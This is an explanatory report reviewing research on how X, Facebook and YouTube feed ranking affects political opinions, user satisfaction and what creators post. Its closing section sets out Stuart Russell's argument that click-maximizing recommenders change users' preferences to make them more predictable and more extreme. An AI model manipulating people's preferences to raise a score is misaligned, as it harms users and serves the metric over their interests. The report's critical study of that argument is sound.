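| Prioritized issues such as inflation, immigration and crime | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

The first row shows, on average, how closely people's priorities matched those of Republicans. Among people who started with the chronological feed, all four differences between those who stayed and those who switched are statistically significant, but none are among people who started with the ranked feed.

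When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events, turning ranking on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21. Turning it off had an estimated effect of 0.02 in the same direction, whereas a complete reversal would have moved opinion back by 0.12. The group that started with the ranked feed was three times as large as the other, so the researchers didn't miss a reversal for lack of participants.

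Neither change altered affective polarization or which party people identified with. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than deeper political identities, which may take much longer than several weeks to shift.

Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed, although the researchers warn that the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. On the question about Trump, the change seems to have been concentrated among his more loyal supporters, which looks more like reinforcing existing leanings than converting people.

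### Why turning ranking off didn't reverse the effect

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost for *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team had not expected the effects to go so clearly in one direction. They found a possible explanation in the accounts people followed.

The ranked feed included posts from accounts people didn't follow, and it showed more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from these newly followed accounts would still appear in their feeds after ranking was turned off.

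Suppose someone follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day. Through the ranked feed, they find and follow five activists who each post ten times a day. If they switch back to the chronological feed, a third of its 150 daily posts will come from those activists.

Gauthier and colleagues checked this by looking at the chronological feeds that participants would have seen at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one. The groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. People who had used the ranked feed for years had presumably followed activists long before, and they kept following them when the researchers turned ranking off.

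This is a plausible explanation for why the effect persists, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that switching to the ranked feed changed opinions. The figures on followed accounts come from the 2,387 people who shared their usernames, only 556 of whom had started with the chronological feed. In a group of that size, a difference of 3.7 percentage points is about ten people.

New follows are also unlikely to explain the whole shift in opinion, because the change in views of Zelensky was twice as large as the change in the share of people following any conservative account. People who had switched to the ranked feed were still using it when they answered the final survey, so the posts it showed them from accounts they never followed may have influenced their views.

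The claim that the effect is hard to reverse rests on comparing two different sets of people, because nobody in the experiment switched to the ranked feed and then back. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they accept that people who reject a platform's default may differ in ways the study didn't measure, such as a desire for control. An experiment that moved the same people from chronological to ranked and back would be a much better test.

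### How the results fit together

Turning off Facebook's ranking had no effect on attitudes, while turning on X's ranking shifted opinions and reordering X's posts changed feelings. Differences in how much politics people saw, what the researchers changed and what they asked about explain most of the apparent conflict.

About half of the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, compared with about 7% of those the median Facebook user saw. The two teams used different classifiers, and the people who shared their X feeds were volunteers, but the gap is far too large for these differences to explain. The same change in ranking would therefore alter much more political content on X than on Facebook. YouTube is probably closer to Facebook, since news of all kinds made up only 11% of viewing time in the Nielsen panel.

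Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded posts in people's Facebook feeds by a third, but uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts. If hostility affects people's feelings more than whether a post comes from their own side, we would expect the second experiment to change those feelings and the first to do very little.

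The chronological Facebook feed fits this explanation less well, because it cut uncivil content by almost half without reducing affective polarization. But Facebook's measure of incivility covered all rude posts, political or not, and there was much less political content for it to apply to.

The studies may have reached different results partly because they asked about different opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization or party loyalty, which is consistent with the Facebook results. The opinions that did change concerned events in the news at the time, including a war and a criminal investigation, and some people may not have had settled views on them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Nyhan and colleagues also asked about policy issues and found no change.

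**Turning ranking off is also different from never having had it.** By 2020, the Facebook participants had used a ranked feed, some for many years, and had joined groups, followed pages and perhaps formed opinions with its help. Switching it off for three months could leave all of that in place. The Facebook results therefore show that a chronological feed isn't a quick cure for polarization, but they don't rule out that ranking helped cause it.

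However, even long-time users can respond quickly to some changes. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, a browser extension moved hostile posts lower in X's ranked feed for people who already used it, and this made them warmer toward the other party within a week. The extension also moved down hostile posts from accounts the participants followed, which a switch to a chronological feed would have left in place.

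Experiments in which people quit a platform can't isolate the effect of the recommender, because those people also lose posts from friends and other accounts they follow, lose their groups, and stop spending time on the site. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which quitting Facebook reduced political polarization. In another experiment, people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election reported somewhat fewer votes for Trump relative to his opponent, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

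### Longer exposure

None of the experiments lasted more than about three months, so critics can argue that the effects build up over years. If turning on X's ranking moved opinion by another 0.12 s.d. every seven weeks, the total after a year would be almost 0.9 s.d., a very large change.

The results from X suggest that the ranked feed's effect doesn't keep growing with longer use. On all three political questions, people who had just spent seven weeks on the ranked feed answered very similarly to people who had been using it all along. On Zelensky, for example, the figures were 40.9% and 41.0%. If the effect kept growing, the long-time users should have been considerably more conservative. The two groups differ in age and education, so the comparison is rough, but it fits an effect that appears within weeks and then levels off.

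A randomized experiment can also miss an effect that spreads from one person to another. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such experiments suit outcomes that depend on each individual separately, and cannot easily establish what causes changes in a whole society. Suppose ranked feeds make half of a town's residents angrier about politics, and their arguments at work and at home make the other half angrier too. A researcher who compared the two halves would find little difference, even though the feeds had led both to become angrier.

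Facebook's experiment with chronological feeds had the same weakness as Twitter's. As Iyer explains, ranking still influenced some of what the chronological group saw, through friends whose own feeds were ranked. It would also affect both groups if it changed what politicians and creators decide to post.

### From opinions to violence

These experiments measured ordinary political attitudes, not radicalization toward violence. A small shift in views on immigration or Ukraine is very different from accepting violence against other groups, and dislike of the other party is common among people who would never hurt anyone. The experiment that removed reshared posts came closest to measuring radicalization because it asked participants whether they supported political violence, but it did so only in a survey.

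The averages could also hide a serious effect on a small share of users. Suppose a feed moved one user in 1,000 by three standard deviations (s.d.), enough to turn a moderate into an extremist, and left everyone else unchanged. The average would shift by only 0.003 s.d. Nyhan and colleagues reported their precision in most detail for affective polarization, where they could detect an effect of 0.019 s.d., about six times as large. On a platform with 231 million American users, one in 1,000 would be 231,000 people.

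## Whether engagement measures what users want

Studies that attribute extreme viewing to user demand infer what people want from what they watch. The counterfactual-bot study, for example, used "preference" to mean the gap between a person's own viewing and what the recommender would have played. Economists call a want inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, as distinct from a stated preference, which is what people say they want.

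What users engage with can differ from what they want. People may click on a post because it makes them angry, or keep scrolling out of habit, and later wish they hadn't. If anger and habit explain much of what they watch, a recommender can predict their behaviour very well without giving them what they want.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would have been right to refill it.

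In their model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. A visit can therefore continue after the reflective self has had enough, until the impulsive self meets an item it doesn't like. On average:

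items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here v is an item's average value to the reflective self, and W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, q is the chance that the reflective self is still interested, and p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", is the chance that the item appealed to the impulsive self.

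Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the platform makes its content more and more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.9, the user views almost twice as many items but gets only a tenth of the benefit. At 0.95, a visit would last 29 items and leave the user 9 points worse off, so the reflective self stays away. The platform's data would show engagement rising steadily until the user suddenly quit.

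Better content can also make visits longer. If the reflective self stayed interested for 19 items and p were 0, the benefit would be 19 instead of 1. The average visit would be 19 items in both cases, so the platform could not tell from visit length whether it was helping its users.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing users' benefit if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items have roughly the same value. They suggest that platforms survey users after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish.

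The model assumes that the platform aims only to benefit its users, so the harm does not depend on greed. But it contains no data on how moreish real platforms are, and it assumes that only the reflective self's wishes count.

An experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* gives the distinction some support. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose items that matched their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt better off with recommendations that matched their ideals, and were more willing to pay for that service and use it again.

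Elon Musk, the owner of X, made a similar distinction in a January 2025 post quoted by Social Media Today. He wrote that X aimed to maximize "unregretted user-seconds" and that the negativity on the site "technically grows user time, but not unregretted user time".

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether X, then called Twitter, showed people posts they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked feed before they could read them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

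Participants then rated all these tweets in random order. They judged the author's emotions and described their own. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility toward the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one in standard deviations (s.d.). A positive number means the ranked feed scored higher.

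| Outcome | Difference (s.d.) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

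When the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets' content instead of the readers, the results were similar.

Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, so engagement was not a bad guide to their tastes in general. The exception was politics, where the ranker selected much angrier tweets than those in the chronological feed, and participants wanted them less. This difference in preference was modest. If the standard deviation of the answers was 0.8 on a scale of 1 (yes), 0 (indifferent) and −1 (no), the difference would equal about one political tweet in seven moving from "yes" to "indifferent".

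Users did not rate the political tweets chosen by the ranker more highly than those in the chronological feed. These ratings rule out a common defence of ranking, which is that people like angrier tweets from accounts they follow but have no way to ask for them. The greater anger in the ranked feed would not have ruled out that defence on its own.

Milli and colleagues also cite Twitter's internal experiments, which found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. They conclude that the ranker satisfied revealed preferences but not stated ones, particularly for politics. However, other tweets in the ranked feed may explain the extra time, so the experiments don't show that unwanted political tweets kept people on the site.

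The participants came from a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The study also measured people's reactions right after they read each tweet, and those reactions may not have lasted.

### The cost of ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's ranked feed, and fewer expressed hostility toward a political side.

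Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat would typically have seen fewer attacks on Democrats but about as many on Republicans. Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, the third feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

Earlier research on Facebook found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that people favour their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. If so, asking users what they want won't remove political bias from a feed.

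Each tweet could have only one of three scores, so many tied. When the researchers broke these ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell considerably without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter had picked about half of them for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. A platform could choose from a far larger supply, so the drawback might be smaller in practice.

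Platforms may not need to choose between engagement and surveys. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that adding survey answers to a ranker can make users more likely to keep using the site. But users click far more often than they answer surveys, so rankers still rely mainly on engagement.

### Posts that don't match users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's general values instead of their opinions of individual posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from their ranked "For You" feed.

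A language model identified the values each post expressed. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed, an effect they called amplification. They compared the results with each person's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

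| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values amplified by the ranked feed | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values amplified by the ranked feed, repeat study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

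People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranker tended to pick posts from those accounts that expressed other values. Across both parties, the correlation for amplification was −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and it disappeared for Republicans in the repeat study.

Epstein and colleagues attribute this to how X learned from replies. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but replies didn't follow this pattern, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A 1% chance of a reply could therefore add as much to a post's score as a 27% chance of a like. If Democrats argued with conservative posts, X would show them more such posts to argue with.

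The study provides only weak evidence for this explanation. The researchers recorded 961 reactions from 149 people, so the figures for replies are based on about 65 replies. They acknowledge that a larger experiment is needed to test whether replies cause the mismatch.

The party difference also has a simpler explanation. Epstein and colleagues seem to have compared everyone's values with one set of amplification figures estimated across all users. The ranker favoured posts about tradition, following rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature. If it did this for everyone, the result would suit Republicans better than Democrats even if X had learned nothing from Democrats' angry replies. They also found that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

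"Misaligned" is too strong a word for these numbers. A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and a person who ranks tradition 15th out of 19 values may not mind posts about it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's announcement, goes further and reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the study's figures for likes and reposts indicate the opposite.

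### X's response

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a reply from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies but wrote that this was "no longer true". According to Bier, in July 2026 X began giving a predicted reply 15 times as much weight if the post came from a friend, which cut "ragebait" roughly tenfold.

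Bier also wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, and that X knew angry replies were leading people to see more of it. His account supports the researchers' explanation better than their own 65 replies do, because X could observe what happened across the whole site. The improvement he claimed is harder to assess, because he gave no data and did not define ragebait, and it does not contradict a study of feeds from 2024.

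X has changed the weights but kept the same basic method. xAI's *X algorithm* describes a 2026 ranker that still scores each post by a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

Some of these predictions concern what users say they don't want. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that the 2023 formula already gave a high weight to the chance that a user would click "not interested". In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of X's public code, Mick reports that the equivalent weight in X's current formula went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in the latest release, while a like counts for 0.708. One predicted "not interested" click would therefore cancel out about 79 predicted likes.

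Mick also found a rule that gives a post no credit for predicted replies if X labels the post as fishing for replies. But one of the switches that controls the rule is not in the public code, so outsiders can't confirm that X is using the rule.

### Problems with asking people

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than surveys. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, people's answers may not predict what they do, and participants may give the answers they think researchers want. Someone who enjoys political fights may be reluctant to admit it. This is less of a problem when people rate individual tweets than when they describe their general values, but 20 rounds of similar questions can make people careless.

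A feed that doesn't match someone's values isn't necessarily faulty, because many people want to know what their opponents think. Epstein told 404 Media that a lot of people probably care about seeing diverse content, though the study had no data on this. Epstein also called a feed that showed people only their own values "a very scary and dark reality".

Engagement may be mostly unrelated to people's values rather than opposed to them. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, re-ranked people's feeds by the values they wanted to see. On average, the new order was almost unrelated to the engagement-based one (correlation 0.06). For individual feeds, the correlation ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so ranking by engagement matched some people's chosen values fairly well and others' badly.

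**Content can also be angry without being radicalizing.** The tweets that Milli and colleagues classed as partisan or hostile came from the everyday feeds of American users, so most were probably ordinary political arguments. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's ranked feed changed some political opinions but did not increase dislike of the other party. A Democrat who keeps arguing with conservative posts may get angrier, but is not in a filter bubble or a rabbit hole.

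### "Algorithm" or "user demand"

The panel and bot studies show that users' choices matter a great deal, but not whether people made those choices on impulse or after reflection. There is some evidence that committed viewers of extremist videos chose them after reflection. Most views of extremist videos in the 2020 browsing data came from people who subscribed to such channels, and subscribing is a more deliberate act than clicking. But browsing records don't show whether the heaviest viewers were glad they had spent so much time on YouTube.

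For most other users, "the algorithm" and "user demand" are compatible explanations. A user may like posts by friends and reply angrily to posts by politicians. Both reactions are the user's own, but X's staff decide how much each counts. If Bier is right, X removed most of its ragebait by changing the weight of one reaction, while its users' tastes presumably stayed much the same. But the ragebait also depended on users, because X had learned from their angry replies to show it.

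Ranking by stated preference could reduce the amount of content people regret seeing, but it would do less to prevent radicalization. A person whose beliefs have become more extreme may sincerely want extreme videos. If YouTube had asked Caleb Cain in 2016 whether he wanted more of the right-wing creators he was watching, he might well have said yes, though he might have answered differently by the time he started a channel to argue against the far right.

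## Whether ranking changes what creators make

Audits, browsing panels and most experiments take the available posts and videos as given, and examine how people find them or react to them. But creators can see which of their posts do well. If ranking rewards anger and creators respond with angrier posts, everyone's feed will become angrier, even for people who have turned ranking off. This could happen even if no viewer were persuaded of anything.

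In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that debates about platforms have missed how ranking affects the supply of information. Clementson describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" that favours some messages and gradually changes what is available to everyone. If so, short experiments could have mixed results on persuasion even while the overall supply of information got worse.

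The process has five steps:

1. A creator publishes a post.
2. The recommender ranks it by predicted engagement, which affects how many people see it.
3. The creator sees the resulting views, likes and comments.
4. The creator makes more of whatever did well.
5. Other creators copy it.

Ranking can also change what gets made without any creator changing style, because it affects who joins and who quits. Suppose that 100 of a platform's 1,000 political creators are angry and the rest are civil. Because of ranking, the number of angry creators grows by 5% a month as newcomers quickly find an audience, while the number of civil ones shrinks by 5% a month as some give up. After a year, 27% of the creators would be angry, up from 10%.

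### Learning from likes and shares

Some of the best evidence for the third, fourth and fifth steps comes from *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues. The researchers collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines forcibly removed from a plane. They trained a classifier to recognize moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

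When the likes and shares on a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. For someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day, that is one extra every three to five days. The estimate controls for the user's follower count, how often they tweeted, their outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets.

Brady and colleagues suggest that this small effect could add up over time and would be larger for politicians, whose feedback can increase by much more than 100%. However, people who had used Twitter for longer responded less to new feedback, which suggests that the effect levels off. They may have made their main adjustments years earlier, in which case the 2–3% figure understates how much they had changed in total.

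Tweets alone can't show what caused the change, so the researchers also ran two experiments on an imitation of Twitter, with 120 participants each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. One group saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the other saw none. Participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, with instructions to earn as many likes as they could.

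In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and both groups chose them more often as the rounds went on. People who had scrolled through outraged tweets were also more likely to pick one in the first round, before they had received any likes, which is evidence of imitation. In the second experiment, the group that had seen only neutral tweets earned more likes for neutral ones and learned to post those, so likes can reinforce restraint as well as outrage.

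None of this evidence isolates the recommender's effect. Twitter's ranking affected how many people saw each tweet, but the researchers didn't measure by how much, and people would see how many likes their tweets got on a chronological platform too. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed contained angrier tweets than the chronological one, which suggests that ranking increased the reward for outrage, but they didn't track the people who wrote the tweets.

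### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

If ranking influences what creators make, they should adjust when a platform changes its ranking. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would promote interaction between friends and family, which the company called "meaningful social interactions". Under the new scoring, some comments and reshares counted 30 times as much as a like.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents, reports that Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017 and the company feared that people might eventually stop using the site. Its tests in August 2018 showed that the change had reduced time spent on Facebook, as expected, but had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users.

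That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best. A BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal posts had trouble getting noticed. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had its own reasons to complain, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

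Political parties also told Facebook that its new ranking had changed what they posted. In an internal report of April 2019, two of the company's researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new ranking. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents but that "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the site. CBS News reports that bad actors were also exploiting the system, and quotes a December 2019 memo about users "posting ever more outrageous things" to earn comments and reactions.

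These reports are valuable because the people who wrote the posts explained why they had changed them. But a party that runs a nasty campaign has a reason to blame Facebook rather than itself, and the 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own posts. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, which doesn't address whether parties changed what they posted in 2018.

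*The Washington Post* compared the Polish complaints with outside data in an article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). Dominik Batorski, founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, found that a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before 2018, but that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared afterward. This supports the claim that the rewards changed.

The parties' behaviour fits less well with the claim that Facebook's ranking change made them more negative. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, became more negative in 2015, after it lost elections and well before Facebook changed its ranking. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. But Batorski examined only official pages, and much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere. For example, Law and Justice's attacks on LGBT "ideology" did not appear on its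 main page.

Poland's far-right Confederation party shows how new creators can increase the supply of far-right posts even if older parties don't become more extreme. The party formed in late 2018, after the ranking change, and won 7% of the vote a year later. Tomasz Grabarczyk, who ran its social media, called Facebook's system a "hate algorithm" but said the party was good at emotional messages, and he credited Facebook with about 70% of its success. But the party also had unusually young and enthusiastic supporters, and the 2015 migrant crisis had already helped far-right parties across Europe.

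In the United States, local Republican parties' posts received twice as many shares in total as local Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more often. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that the researchers thought the change might be responsible, but couldn't be sure without seeing the algorithm. The finding also doesn't show whether the parties changed what they posted in response.

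Facebook later reversed part of the change. According to CBS News, it cut the weight of an "angry" reaction from five points to 1.5, then to zero in September 2020. If parties had become negative partly to earn those points, their posts should have become milder afterwards. Grabarczyk told the *Post* a year later that the Confederation hadn't noticed much impact. But that is only one party's impression, and angry comments could still raise a post's ranking.

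### Whether creators or viewers lead on YouTube

Chandio and Nithyanand tried to work out whether creators or viewers change first. They compared new uploads with what two groups watched, the 52 people who became more willing to support lawbreaking or violence and the 286 who changed little. They identified 34 channels that the first group watched especially heavily and 203 that it watched less than expected.

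Videos on the 34 channels contained almost 40% more angry language. But 70% of those channels covered news and politics, compared with 34% of the others, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the 52 preferred angrier creators to calmer ones on the same subjects.

To infer whether uploads led viewing or viewing led uploads, the researchers used a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series of measurements helps predict another beyond what the second series' own past predicts. They ran the test in both directions and removed from the upload series any video their participants had watched, so that no video appeared in both series.

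| Group | Language for which uploads predicted later viewing | Language for which viewing predicted later uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 52 people who became more extreme | Anger, power, out-groups | Anger |
| 286 people who changed little | None | Negative sentiment, out-groups |

The researchers conclude that creators mostly led viewers in the first group, while creators and viewers responded to each other's anger. In the second group, viewers appeared to lead.

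The table summarizes 24 tests, and six were significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one (24 × 0.05 = 1.2). But the researchers reported the best of several time lags for each test. If they had tried five independent lags, chance would produce about five significant results (24 × (1 − 0.95⁵) ≈ 5.4). The lags overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it is probably high enough that no single result in the table is reliable.

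Fifty-two people are also far too few to influence what CNN uploads. If their viewing predicts later videos, it must reflect a wider audience or events in the news. The study has no data on recommendations, so even if creators and viewers do influence each other, that might happen through subscriptions instead of ranking.

### Other influences on supply

Creators also respond to financial incentives, which don't always reward anger. Zuckerberg said in 2021 that advertisers consistently tell Facebook they don't want their ads next to harmful or angry content. A creator who lives on advertising therefore has a reason to stay mild, while one who lives on donations from devoted fans, as Munger and Phillips describe, has much less reason to. Competition can push creators toward extremes under any ranking system, because a newcomer may need a more startling angle to stand out.

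Creators may be following their audience. If people like angry posts, a creator will learn that from a chronological feed too. Ranking makes a difference if it widens the gap in likes between angry and mild posts. Suppose people like 6% of the angry posts they see and 5% of the mild ones. If every post reaches 1,000 people, an angry post gets 60 likes and a mild one gets 50. If a ranker then shows the angry post to 2,000 people because it did slightly better, it gets 120 likes, more than twice as many as the mild post, even though the audience only slightly prefers anger.

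Creators can also respond to a ranker they misunderstand. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research in which some creators believed that recommenders favour provocative content and adjusted their work. People who believe this may turn to clickbait or conspiracy posts to get noticed. A false belief could change what creators make as much as a true one, and if a platform stopped rewarding anger, its content might not improve until creators noticed.

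Ranking can also improve the supply of content. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that uses its recommender to encourage production and increase its advertising revenue. When the recommender sets a quality threshold, skilled creators put in just enough effort to reach it and less skilled ones drop out. The platform may also show some viewers content that isn't worth their time, because the extra attention encourages creators to make better content for others. Whether the supply gets better or worse therefore depends on what the platform rewards.

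### How researchers could detect a change in supply

Munger, who co-wrote the supply-and-demand study, objects in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful* that the Meta election experiments looked only for effects on individual users. The experiments could not change the platform's history or its effects on creators. He believes that audience feedback to creators is by far the largest effect of social media, but he bases this on his supply-and-demand model, not on a measurement.

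Suppose ranking has led parties to make 80% of their posts negative instead of 50%. Researchers move some users to a chronological feed, where 80% of party posts are negative, and compare them with users of the ranked feed, where 85% are. They find a difference of five percentage points, but the full effect of ranking is 35. Recruiting more users wouldn't help, because both groups read posts by the same parties.

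The most direct solution would be to change the ranking for everyone in a random set of countries or language communities, then compare what creators posted there and elsewhere over the next year or two. Facebook has already varied its ranking by place and topic. In spring 2020 it gave less weight to predicted comments and reshares further down the sharing chain for civic and health posts, and Hagey and Horwitz report that it was making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. To learn much about how ranking affects what creators post, Facebook would have to choose the countries at random and include enough of them to average out the effects of elections, wars and other local events.

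A cheaper experiment would randomize creators. A platform could give extra reach to the civil posts of some creators, chosen at random, and check whether they went on to write more civil posts than a comparison group. This would measure how creators learn from the performance of their own posts, but it would underestimate the total effect if creators in the comparison group copied the successful posts.

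Some rankings also have cut-offs, where similar posts can end up in different positions almost by chance. *Personalization, Engagement, and Content Quality on Social Media* uses a cut-off in the ranking on Reddit's politics community to estimate how a post's position affects the number of comments it receives. Researchers could follow the people who wrote posts near such a cut-off and test whether those whose angry posts happened to rank higher wrote more angry posts afterwards. Because the posts would be similar, this would separate the effect of ranking from the audience's taste for anger.

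Researchers may not always need a company's cooperation. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes experiments on Bluesky, a social network whose open design lets outsiders change the recommender on the live site. But an experimental recommender would have to reach a large share of a creator's audience to affect what the creator makes. If only 1% of a creator's readers used the recommender, the creator would hardly see a difference in their metrics.

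## The argument from recommenders to harm by blind optimization

Writers on AI safety use recommenders as an example of a more general danger, that a system can do great harm that nobody intends by maximizing a score. If the example holds, simple software has already done such harm, so the danger doesn't depend on future technology.

### Russell's argument and its critics

The best-known version of this argument comes from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell writes that social media algorithms typically maximize the chance that a user clicks on the items shown. He argues that they do this by changing what the user likes, rather than by finding items the user already likes: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" (quoted in Freitas-Groff, 2021, *Is there evidence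 that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*).

Russell argues that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm that learns to alter minds to get clicks will make people more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences and asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. He later repeated the argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures, where, according to Computing's *Social media*, he claimed that these algorithms had already been more successful than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

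Ashton and Franklin (2022) present Russell's passage as the origin of their work on how AI systems manipulate preferences. Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that work on recommenders could do a lot of good because of their scale, and might also help align other AI systems. They conceded in an October 2021 update that the evidence of concrete harms was weak and speculative.

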